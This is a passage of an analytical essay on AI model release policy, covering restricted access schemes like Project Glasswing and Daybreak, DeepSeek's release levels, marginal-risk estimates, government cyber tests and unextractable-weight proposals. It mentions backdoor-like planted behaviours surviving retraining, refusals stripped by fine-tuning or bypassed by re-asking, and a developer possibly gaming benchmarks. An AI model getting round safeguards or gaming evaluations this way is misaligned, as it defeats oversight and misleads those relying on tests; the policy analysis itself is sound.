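Amodei's proposal for mandatory tests would partly address this, because it would cover closed models as well. But a hosted model's safety depends on filters that the developer can change the day after a test, and on how carefully the developer's staff read the logs. Inspectors would need to return regularly and see those logs, which contain customers' private conversations.

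Supporters of closed access can also point out that publishing a model's weights doesn't make it transparent, since outsiders' tests can miss hidden behaviours. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, researchers have found that deliberately planted behaviours can survive further training, including training meant to remove them. This is a sound objection to assuming that open models are safe because they are open, but it applies equally to closed models, which outsiders can examine even less.

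### The developer's commercial interest

Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, was among those who said Anthropic was lobbying to hamper Chinese competitors that threaten its business. Amodei denies this, and says that although a ban on Chinese open models would protect American AI companies from competition, that has never been his goal.

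Amodei's denial is believable on the ban, since he opposes one. But his other proposals would also help Anthropic. Chip controls would slow its Chinese rivals, and action against distillation would protect its product. Testing would cost Anthropic money too, but a large company can bear that cost more easily than a small one. Amodei supports exempting less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, which would reduce this advantage.

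Whether a company gives up sales for safety is a better guide to its motives. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview out of general release from April 2026, though many customers would presumably have paid for it. This counts in the company's favour, but calling a model too dangerous to sell is also good advertising. DeepSeek's willingness to consider withholding weights is perhaps more persuasive, because openness has been one of its main attractions. But Inc. Russia notes that closing its best models could make business customers more dependent on DeepSeek's cloud service.

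A developer's commercial motive for keeping a model closed doesn't make the safety argument wrong, but it is a reason to have someone else decide when a model is too dangerous to publish.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, gives selected organisations access to the model Mythos Preview so that they have a head start in finding flaws in their own software. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They use the model on Anthropic's terms and never receive its weights.

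By 22 May, after less than two months of work, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The figure is the company's own, but it helps explain why checking and repairing flaws had become slower than finding them. In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from over fifteen countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet the company's security requirements first. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

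The scheme can fail if an attacker takes over a partner's account or steals a list of unrepaired flaws. The scheme is also very small. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to need the most advanced tools, and about 200 partners are at most 0.1% of that. A hospital outside the scheme benefits only if one of its suppliers is a partner.

The head start won't last long, either. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. Glasswing makes much more sense as a way to use that time than as a permanent way of deciding who may have good defences.

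### OpenAI's Daybreak

CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI's answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* describes Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for security work, as a more open but still carefully gated alternative to Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos. Daybreak has two tiers above ordinary access, Blue and Red. The programme offers "reduced refusals", meaning that the model will help with more security work than it does for ordinary customers.

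| | Ordinary access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Any customer | Individuals and organisations | Businesses and other organisations |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| Astra, a more tightly restricted model | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Access |
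| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Access after separate approval |

OpenAI requires individual applicants to be adults with a paid plan, prove their identity and sign in with a physical security key, a small device that prevents anyone from logging in with a stolen password alone. Blue is for work such as reading suspicious code and responding to attacks. Red also covers building working exploits and simulating attacks on systems the customer has permission to test, though some safeguards stay on. Approved customers must turn on Daybreak for the particular project or request, and they may not resell the access or build it into a product for outsiders.

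Identity checks can't establish what an approved user intends to do. Code that breaks into a company's server looks much the same whether or not the company has agreed to the test, and OpenAI usually can't see any contract authorizing it. A dishonest employee of an approved firm could therefore misuse the tool until someone noticed it in the records. Part of OpenAI's answer is that it would know whom to hold responsible, which is a deterrent for somebody with a career to lose.

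Small organisations often rely on outside security firms, but Daybreak Red's rule against third-party access stops a firm from passing its access on to them. OpenAI has a separate partner programme for this, so these organisations depend on which firms OpenAI chooses.

### Publication after a delay or a test

Developers can also delay publishing the weights, which gives defenders some time before everyone gets the model. Z.ai did a version of this with GLM-5.3. According to Ding and Anderson, the company carried out security reviews and told organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it released the weights in August 2026.

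How long to delay publication depends on what the delay is for. A month may be enough for a few large companies to repair flaws that the model has found, but customers also have to install the repairs, and some never will. In biology, a delay of months would help much less if Amodei is right that defences take years. Fixing the date in advance also means that publication goes ahead even if nobody has done the work. Tying publication to a test result or to the number of systems repaired would be safer, although a developer could then postpone it indefinitely and call the delay a precaution.

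A developer can instead immediately publish a weaker version that users can keep, as Tencent did with Hy4. This approach fails if someone can train the missing ability back in at low cost, so the useful test is to measure how much the ability improves after a determined attempt to restore it.

### DeepSeek's three levels

Under its December policy, DeepSeek would decide on access model by model. It would compare each model with other companies' models to rate it on four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control over AI.

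| Level | Results in a risk area | Before DeepSeek publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest existing open-weight model | Routine evaluation |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Analysis against set "red lines" and approval by an internal ethics committee; perhaps release in stages |
| L3 | At or above the leading frontier model | No publication unless the analysis shows a sufficient safety margin, with an internal record |

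If a model at L3 failed, DeepSeek could postpone its release, publish a different version or limit some of its abilities. It would judge website and API access separately from the release of weights, so it could sell access to a model whose weights it had withheld. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) also reports the conditions.

The scale measures a model against its competitors, so a model's level can change even if the model doesn't. Suppose the best open model scores 60 on a hacking test and DeepSeek's new model scores 65, which puts it at L2. If Moonshot then publishes a model that scores 70, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and needs only a routine evaluation. This is partly reasonable, because an attacker could use Moonshot's model anyway. But if every company followed the same rule, the least cautious one would set the standard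 for all of them.

DeepSeek would also be judging itself, and outsiders wouldn't see the record of its safety margin. The policy is voluntary, so DeepSeek could abandon it, and its current status is unclear. The file was gone from DeepSeek's website by 4 December, the day after it appeared, and the description in 凤凰网 relies on copies that other people had saved.

### Sequoia's proposal for licensed distillation

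Sequoia Capital, an American venture-capital firm, suggests selling some of a closed model's abilities to other developers. Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to train competing models on the replies of Claude and GPT, but developers can lawfully train on the replies of many open Chinese models. The American laboratory Thinking Machines, for example, used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early fine-tuning of its Inkling model. Sequoia argues that American companies are therefore training on the replies of Chinese models that may themselves have been trained on replies from Claude or GPT.

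Under Sequoia's proposal, verified companies in the United States and allied countries could buy the right to train on a frontier model's answers. The seller would meter and audit their use. Access would lag behind the newest models and cover only agreed abilities. The most sensitive biological and hacking abilities could stay off limits. Buyers could publish the resulting models or keep them private. If frontier companies didn't offer such licences voluntarily, Sequoia suggests the government could make them a condition of large federal contracts.

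Sequoia, a venture-capital firm, has an interest in the outcome because it owns shares in start-ups, and many start-ups would benefit from cheaper access to strong models. The essay praises Reflection, a start-up that builds open models, without saying whether Sequoia has invested in it.

A fee based only on volume would probably be far too low to persuade sellers. At an assumed $25 per million tokens, two billion tokens of replies would cost $50,000, which is very little for help in building a competitor. Sellers would have to charge mainly for the right to train, and might set a price that few start-ups could pay.

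The restrictions would also be hard to maintain. If a licensed company published its model, anyone could distil from it, including the Chinese laboratories that the scheme is meant to exclude. Leaving out dangerous subjects may not be enough either, if Anthropic is right that training on general reasoning can strengthen a student model's abilities in biology and hacking. The seller could reduce this risk by licensing only older models, or by testing each student model before its developer released the weights.

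## What published weights add to misuse, and how long secrecy delays it

Someone planning a crime can already use search engines, older open models and whatever help they can get from a hosted model. Only the additional harm that a newly published model makes possible, which researchers call its marginal risk, should count against it. Keeping a model's weights secret delays this harm until someone publishes an equally capable model. In 2026, the best open models were three to eight months behind the best closed ones, depending on who measured the lag and how.

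### Harm with the model and without it

The definition is a subtraction:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes − expected harm if it doesn't

Suppose 1,000 people a year try to break into hospital computers, and 5% of them, or 50, succeed with the tools they have now. If a new open model raises the success rate to 6%, there are 60 break-ins, and publication accounts for 10 of them. If the model also makes hacking easy enough to attract another 500 people, there are 90 break-ins, and publication accounts for 40. Testers can estimate how much a model improves an attacker's chances, but it is much harder to know how many more people will try.

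How much harm a release adds also depends on what others would have published anyway. If another company is about to publish an equally capable model, the extra harm lasts only until it does. But if every developer compares its model with the best open one, each can truthfully report a small increase in harm while the total keeps growing. For example, ten releases that each raise the number of successful attacks by 10% multiply it by about 2.6.

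### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to estimate how dangerous a skilled attacker could make them (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing requests and then to do as well as possible on dangerous biology and hacking tasks. They compared the altered model with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with open models from other developers.

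The altered model did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. In biology it did slightly better than existing open models on some tests, but the researchers concluded that it didn't substantially advance what was already available. Independent scores for general ability are consistent with this. On the Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, gpt-oss-120b scores 141, o3 scores 147, and a Qwen model that Alibaba published eleven days before gpt-oss-120b scores 146.

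OpenAI was judging its own product, but it was right to remove the refusals first, since anyone who downloads the weights can do the same. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that safeguards hardly hindered testing. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past these refusals by asking a few more times.

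The study's main weakness is that it measured what people could do with the model in August 2025, and people keep finding better ways to train and combine published models.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Removing refusals doesn't help an attacker if the model never learned the information. To test this idea, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch in *Deep Ignorance*, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove documents about dangerous biology. The models trained on filtered data did much worse on questions about biological threats and about as well as the others on unrelated tasks.

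The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with protections added after training. Filtering holds up much better than refusal training, and it is one of the few protections a developer can ship inside the weights.

Filtering has a large gap, however. When the researchers put the missing information in the prompt, the filtered models could use it, so someone who can find the right documents can get round the protection. The experiment also used small models. Kimi K3 is about 400 times larger and might be able to use the ordinary biology that remained to work out some of what the filter removed. Filtering looks much less promising for hacking, because repairing a flaw takes much the same knowledge as exploiting it.

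### Novices in a biology laboratory

A model can provide detailed information about viruses without making an untrained person competent at laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial of this, in which 153 novices were given laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. One group could use AI models and the other only the internet.

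Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but even that could have been chance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

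This is evidence against a large effect, but not against a moderate one. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6%, a trial of this size would have had less than a one in three chance of detecting it. Too few novices finished for the comparison of completion rates to be informative either way, so the results on individual tasks are more useful.

The trial compared AI with the internet, not open models with closed ones, but it is still relevant to published weights because open models have since caught up with the closed models of mid-2025 in general ability. On Epoch's index, Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot published in April 2026, scores 152, while o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each score 147. The trial gives a rough idea of what novices can get from downloaded models now, and a much poorer idea of what they could get from frontier models. No trial with 2026 models seems to have followed.

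Results from written tests are more worrying. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models already outperformed PhD-level experts on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, on writing laboratory protocols and on troubleshooting experiments. Both results can be right, because good instructions don't give a beginner practical skill. People with laboratory training might get much more from the same instructions. They are probably the greater danger, and the trial didn't include them.

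### Government tests of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4

AISI and its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot released the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two kinds of attack. For ExploitBench, the testers gave the model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and asked it to build working attacks. The second test, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

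| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws turned into full control of the program | | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average steps reached in the network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The best closed models completed the whole network attack in six or seven of ten attempts. K3 did so once. UK AISI and CAISI conclude from this that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own after someone has given it a way in. The simulation was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. But if K3's true success rate were 10%, an attacker with a downloaded copy would need only 22 attempts for a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

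K3 looked much less dangerous for exploits, taking full control through none of the 41 flaws tested. That result doesn't show that K3 is useless for attacking browsers. A model that could take full control through 7% of such flaws would still fail on all 41 about one time in twenty. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, a test of a copy on the security company's own machines, also found strong performance on short tasks, some of which involved browser exploits.

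K3's marginal risk is what it adds beyond GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download. The gap between the two was substantial on the network and smaller on exploits. Comparing K3 with the American models overstates what people could already do, because the testers had switched off those models' safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do.

In its test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) looked at general ability as well as hacking. It used nine benchmarks in five fields, some of them unpublished, and chose them before it saw the results. To combine the scores, it borrowed a method from school examinations. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

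pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's ability scale, V4 scores 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 1,260. This 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 has about fourteen times V4's odds of solving a given task. If V4 has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would succeed 93% of the time.

By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 matched American models that were about two months old. CAISI found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. V4 did well on the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported but noticeably worse on some it hadn't, such as a private set of programming tasks. DeepSeek may have trained for the well-known tests or picked flattering ones to report. Either way, a developer's own scores are a poor basis for judging how much its model adds to misuse.

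### How researchers measure the lag

Epoch's four-month lag is an average over the first five months of 2026. For each day, its researchers took the best open model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. They counted the open model as matching the closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of simulations that allow for uncertainty in the scores. If they required a strictly higher score, the lag would be six months.

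The choice of rule affects how far behind Kimi K2.6 appears. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed K2.6's score by 18 November 2025, so under the strict rule K2.6 was at least five months behind at release, and the lag kept growing until someone published a better open model. But the two scores are less than two points apart, well within the margin of error.

Epoch warns that its method may understate the true gap. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, as CAISI found with DeepSeek, and companies sometimes keep their best models unreleased and therefore unscored. AISI's estimate overstates the gap because its testers did not make the special effort a determined attacker would make to get the most out of the open models.

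AISI estimated the lag in hacking from two sets of tests. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI trusts the second comparison less because there were only a few networks. In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. AISI warns against applying these figures to other abilities, or assuming that open models will repeat the recent jumps in closed models' hacking skill.

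Later evidence supports this caution. In October, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3, then the strongest open model for hacking, was six to seven months behind the best closed models (*Open-weight models*). Z.ai's own scores had suggested almost no lag. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws.

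| Evaluator | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January, general ability | 4 months, or 6 on the strict rule |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the shortest estimate, using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another general measure. GLM-5.2 scored 51, the same as a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. Anthropic's Fable 5, released days before GLM-5.2, scored 60. All these lags measure how old closed models were when open ones matched them, so the wait for an open model as good as Fable could be longer or shorter.

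Attackers also care about price. A long attempt on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For some purposes, seventy attempts with the weaker DeepSeek model may be worth more than one with Opus, which costs about the same in total.

### How long the restriction on Mythos held

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected defenders from April 2026, which is the best available test of how much such a delay helps. R Street Institute argues in *Model Panic* that the restriction failed within weeks. Its main evidence is that the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got comparable results by running several older open models in parallel. It adds that the Japanese developer Sakana AI reported matching Mythos and Fable with Fugu, a system that coordinates several models.

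R Street is right that Mythos was not the only way to find those flaws. But Vidoc and Aisle knew that the code contained flaws worth finding, and R Street doesn't say how many false alarms the open models raised. It also doesn't claim that the two firms used those models to build working attacks, which was Mythos's more unusual ability. Sakana's result is the company's claim about its own product.

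OpenAI released GPT-5.5, another closed model, on 23 April, and it became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Anthropic's lead on that test therefore lasted a few weeks at most. But OpenAI still held the weights and could filter customers' requests.

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) prematurely declared the argument over in June, after the cybersecurity agencies of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned organisations to prepare for faster attacks. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking when it appeared, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. A month later, K3 still couldn't take full control of a browser component through any of the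 41 flaws.

By autumn, Uren's claim was easier to defend. Epoch reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim. The model worked from security fixes that Mozilla had made public but had not yet delivered to users. Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights in August, four to five months after Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview.

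GLM-5.3 had not necessarily caught up with Mythos in general. If Epoch counted its six-to-seven-month lag from GLM-5.3's release in August, the model was at the level closed models had reached in January or February, before Mythos appeared. Working backwards from a published fix is also easier than finding an unknown flaw. Secrecy therefore seems to have delayed people by a few weeks if they were looking for flaws in code they had reason to suspect, by four to five months if they were building attacks from fixes, and by longer if they wanted everything Mythos could do.

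Nobody has shown how much crime followed from publishing model weights. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a security consultant who saw hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them. These discussions are evidence of interest, but not of additional successful attacks.

### What Mozilla did with the time

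Mozilla, which makes Firefox, is the best documented case of a defender using the delay. In April 2026 it fixed 423 security bugs, about as many as in the previous fourteen months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

Mythos accounts for only part of the change. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model available to any customer, had already found 22 Firefox flaws in two weeks, 14 of them serious. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the change both to the models and to Mozilla's better methods of directing them. According to jc-aiwiki's notes on an essay by Epoch researchers, the researchers also doubted how much Mythos had improved the search for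 flaws, because defenders had begun spending far more on searching at the same time. They thought its improvement at building attacks was much clearer.

Fixing a flaw can also create a short-term danger, because attackers can use the fix to find the flaw and target anyone who hasn't installed it. This mattered less when few people had the skill to work backwards from a fix to an attack. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview did it for 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes without help, and for 8 of 21 fixes to the core of Windows without access to the source code. GLM-5.3 lets people outside any vetting scheme do some of this too.

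The value of a four-month delay therefore depends heavily on how quickly users install updates. Suppose a software company spends the first two months finding and fixing flaws, leaving its customers two months to install the fixes before an open model catches up. If users update half of the remaining unprotected machines each month, a quarter are still exposed at the end of those two months. If updating half takes three months, as it might with hospital equipment that staff can't easily switch off, 63% are still exposed. Firefox, which delivers fixes to hundreds of millions of users, is close to the best case.

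By the same calculation, a very short delay achieves little. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks for a security review, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Even at the faster installation rate, about 70% of machines would still lack a fix released on the first day when those two weeks ended.

### When the delay runs out in biology

For an attack that a particular defence would stop, the period of danger is

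exposed time = time needed for the defence − delay before attackers get the capability

If a software company and its customers need five months to fix a flaw, delaying misuse by four months leaves them exposed for one month, and delaying it by eight months covers them until the fix is in place. If a defence against a new virus takes three years, the same delays leave 32 and 28 months of exposure. Doubling the delay therefore removes the remaining exposure in the software case but cuts it by only an eighth in the biological one.

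Three years may be too pessimistic for some diseases. The first Covid-19 vaccines were authorised about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, though most of the world waited much longer for doses. But their developers knew which virus to target. While a model is secret, nobody knows which virus an attacker might choose, so defenders often can't start work on an equivalent of the patch.

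A delay can still help with general precautions, such as checks by companies that make DNA to order, or better ventilation in public buildings. These work against many threats and don't depend on what any one model can do. However, governments would already have to be putting them in place, because four months is barely enough time to approve the funding.

The trial by Hong and colleagues is some evidence that the models of mid-2025 had not reached the point where this matters for novices. If a later model does, delaying publication by a few months won't solve the problem. The developer would have to remove the dangerous ability in a way that survives further training, which *Deep Ignorance* partly achieved in small models, or keep the weights private until there is a defence. Keeping them private would work only until another developer published an equally capable model.

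## What the on-chain proposals would change

People who build AI on blockchains saw the June shutdown as proof of what they had been saying for years. Jake Brukhman, chief executive of the crypto investment firm CoinFund, said that access to AI is "at the pleasure of big private companies" and subject to "the whim of the government", according to The Defiant's *Fable's Shutdown Hands Crypto Its Case for Decentralized AI*. Erik Voorhees, founder of the privacy-focused AI app Venice, posted, "There's a reason we built Venice." Illia Polosukhin, co-founder of the blockchain project NEAR, wants a permissionless network of machines to answer encrypted requests, so that nobody can easily read or block them.

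All three have money at stake, so none is a neutral judge of whether the technology works, though their arguments may still be right. CoinFund co-led a $7.6 million investment in Pluralis, the company that splits models across many machines. Weiss (2025), in *Pluralis raises $7.6 million from prominent investors to take on OpenAI*, reported that the investors bought equity and received a warrant for any cryptocurrency Pluralis might launch later. On 18 June, NEAR's tokens (tradable units, not pieces of text) had a total market value of about $2.9 billion, and Venice's about $0.7 billion.

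Brukhman made the fullest case in a post on 13 June, arguing that the world has enough ordinary graphics processors to compete with the frontier laboratories and that new training methods can put them to use. He also said that open models often earn too little to pay for frontier training. Stephanie reports in *CoinFund founder says Anthropic order proves AI control risk* that he suggested Pluralis's split weights as one solution, because a network could sell access to a model that no participant can take away.

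### Four layers

These proposals concern training, ownership, inference and payment. A project can decentralise any of these without changing the others, and in each case most of the work happens off-chain.

| Layer | What a ledger can hold | What stays on ordinary machines |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Who took part and what they are owed | The data, the weights and all the training computation |
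| Ownership | Each holder's tokens and the rule for sharing income | The model that earns the income |
| Inference | Deposits, and the results of checks on the machines | The user's prompt, the model and its reply |
| Payment | Transfers of tokens | The app that customers use, and the exchange of tokens for ordinary money |

Nous Research fine-tuned its Hermes 4.3 model on Psyche, its decentralised network, whose machines sit in several data centres and communicate over the internet. It then published the weights. But Nous started from Seed-OSS-36B-Base, which another developer had pre-trained. Venice runs open-weight models such as DeepSeek's, so it also depends on companies that publish their weights.

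Pluralis tested its training system, Agora, in a public run in May and June 2026. According to *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), the system kept the accounts of participants and their machines in PostgreSQL, an ordinary database, not on a blockchain.

### Tokens as shares in a model

Pluralis's founder, Alexander Long, argues that volunteers will never supply enough computing power to train a frontier model, so contributors need a way to make money. In *A Third Path* (2025), he proposes paying them with part-ownership of the finished model. This would not work if every contributor could copy the weights, because any of them could then sell the same replies more cheaply and keep the income. Long concludes that no participant may ever hold the full set of weights.

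The venture-capital firm USV, which co-led the investment with CoinFund, calls the result a "protocol-owned" model, with income from its use going back to contributors. Suppose such a network earned $1 million a month, paid $600,000 to the people whose machines ran the model, and divided the rest among the holders of one million tokens. Each token would bring in 40 cents a month, so someone who earned 5,000 tokens during training would receive $2,000 a month. A smart contract could make these payments automatically.

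Somebody would still have to measure how much each machine contributed to the training and report it to the ledger. Contributors could sell their tokens before the model had any customers. The buyers would then be paying for the training in the hope that customers would come later.

### Slices that stop fitting together

A language model processes text in layers, one after another. Pluralis gives each machine a few consecutive layers, called a stage, and has several machines hold copies of each stage in case one drops out. Splitting the model this way doesn't by itself keep it secret, because an attacker can copy one stage, leave, and rejoin under a new name to copy another. Suppose a model has 20 stages with five copies of each, and in each round the network picks machines at random from a large pool to hold them. An attacker who controls 1% of the pool would have an 88% chance of seeing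 every stage within 100 rounds.

Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, propose to keep changing the weights so that stages copied at different times don't work together. In a simplified version, the first of two neighbouring stages ends by multiplying its result by a matrix V (a table of numbers), and the second begins by multiplying what it receives by a matrix U. One machine draws a random matrix T that has an inverse, sends it to the other, and the two stages become:

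V → V T  and  U → T⁻¹ U

The changes cancel because V T T⁻¹ U = V U, so the model's replies stay the same. Both machines then delete T. If T were the number 2, the first machine would double its result and the second would halve it. An attacker who had copied the first stage before the change and the second after it would get half the right value. In a model with a billion parameters, T might be a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix, and the attacker would need the product of every T applied between the two copies.

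Someone who copies two stages just one change apart can still match them, so the network makes newcomers wait for two changes before they get a stage. For the usual kind of language model, Long and colleagues calculate that an attacker needs every stage within three consecutive steps. If p is the attacker's share of the pool, R the number of copies of each stage, S the number of stages and N the number of steps, then

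q = 1 − (1 − p)^(3R)

chance of getting the whole model = 1 − (1 − q^S)^(N − 2)

where q is the chance of getting one particular stage within three steps. With a change every 30 seconds, a year has about 1.05 million steps. In the example with 20 stages and five copies, an attacker with 1% of the machines would have a chance of about one in 100 billion over that year. An attacker with 5% would have a chance of about 98%.

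The formula assumes that the network randomly reassigns machines to stages at every step. Long and colleagues would keep each machine in its current stage, which would make an attack harder. Even so, their general assumption that most participants are honest looks too weak, because a dishonest minority of a few per cent might be enough for an attack, depending on the number of stages and copies. A wealthy laboratory or a government could supply that many machines under false names.

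Long and colleagues tested the method on two models with roughly half a billion and one billion parameters. Ten thousand changes had almost no effect on how well the models predicted text, provided the machines kept a high-precision copy of the weights. They estimate that a change every 30 seconds would make inference take 3% longer and need 10% more graphics memory. Three small models they trained with the method did as well as models trained without it.

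They then simulated a theft by joining stages of a one-billion-parameter Llama model from different times and fine-tuning the result. At first, the joined model predicted text about as badly as an untrained one. Fine-tuning it to a fixed standard took at least 60% of the computation needed to reach that standard from scratch. If that held for a training run costing $28 million, a thief would have to spend about $17 million.

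All these tests simulated the network on a single machine, and none looked for leaks through side channels such as the timing of a machine's work. Long and colleagues also describe an attack that would require very few resources. Someone who could get the same text processed at two different times, and see the intermediate results, could calculate the missing matrix. They consider this impractical and easy to prevent, but the prevention would have to be reliable because anyone who buys access to the network can choose what text to send.

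Pluralis apparently did not use the method in the Agora run. The run used AdamW, a common procedure for updating weights, which Long and colleagues avoided because part of the information it stores can't be converted when the weights change. Pluralis could also have put the whole model together despite the split, because it had at least four machines of its own in every stage.

### Shared ownership of a closed model

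Long says his one compromise is that nobody ever sees the full weights. His claim that this "gives you every benefit of open-source" is hard to accept. A project like this can publish its code and training data, which is more than most developers of open-weight models do, but outsiders couldn't download the finished model, fine-tune a private copy or examine what happens inside it. Hugging Face couldn't have used such a model in July without sending the stolen credentials to other people's computers.

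Long also claims that his approach is easier to audit than published weights. But in a later paper, he and his colleagues acknowledge that unextractable models prevent people from inspecting or disabling the weights, which rules out some safety evaluations, and that they could help someone run a harmful AI service without fear of a takedown. They suggest that participants jointly monitor the model's behaviour and enforce rules on its use. That could work if participants can read the requests, but Polosukhin wants requests to be encrypted from end to end, which would prevent participants from checking what users ask for.

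Keeping the weights secret also doesn't protect against distillation. Anthropic can hinder distillation by closing suspicious accounts, but this would be much harder on a network that served anonymous customers and couldn't read their prompts. Its token holders could therefore lose income to a distilled copy even if nobody stole any of the weights.

### Locked models that people can download

The Sentient Foundation, which works with university researchers, has proposed giving users the whole model but requiring them to get the owner's permission for each use. Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming "Open AI"*, call this OML, for "open-access, monetizable and loyal".

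Under this scheme, a user's computer would derive a short code from the prompt and send only that code to the owner's service. The service would check that the user had paid and was following the rules, then use a secret key to produce a permission code valid only for that prompt. The user would give the prompt and the permission code to the downloaded model, which should give a useless reply if the code is missing or invalid. The owner would receive payment for each request without needing to see the prompt, and a smart contract could make the rules for granting permission public.

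The attacker has the entire file. In an ordinary program, a skilled person can often find and remove the instruction that checks for permission. Cheng and colleagues therefore require that no practical attack produce a version of the model that works without permission, even after the attacker has bought many valid codes and kept the replies. This standard is demanding because the attacker could also use those replies for distillation. Defining the standard doesn't show that anyone can build a large model that meets it.

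Fingerprinting, which Sentient has also pursued, is much easier. Before publishing a model, the owner trains it to give unusual replies to a few secret prompts. If a commercial service later gives the same replies, it is probably running that model. If an unrelated model had a one in 1,000 chance of matching each reply, it would match three by accident only once in a billion tries.

A fingerprint can help an owner prove where a model came from, but it doesn't stop anyone from using the model. The owner can't test a copy that someone runs in private, and a dishonest host might train the fingerprints away or block odd-looking prompts. A smart contract could help by holding a deposit from each licensed host that the owner could claim if the host broke the terms.

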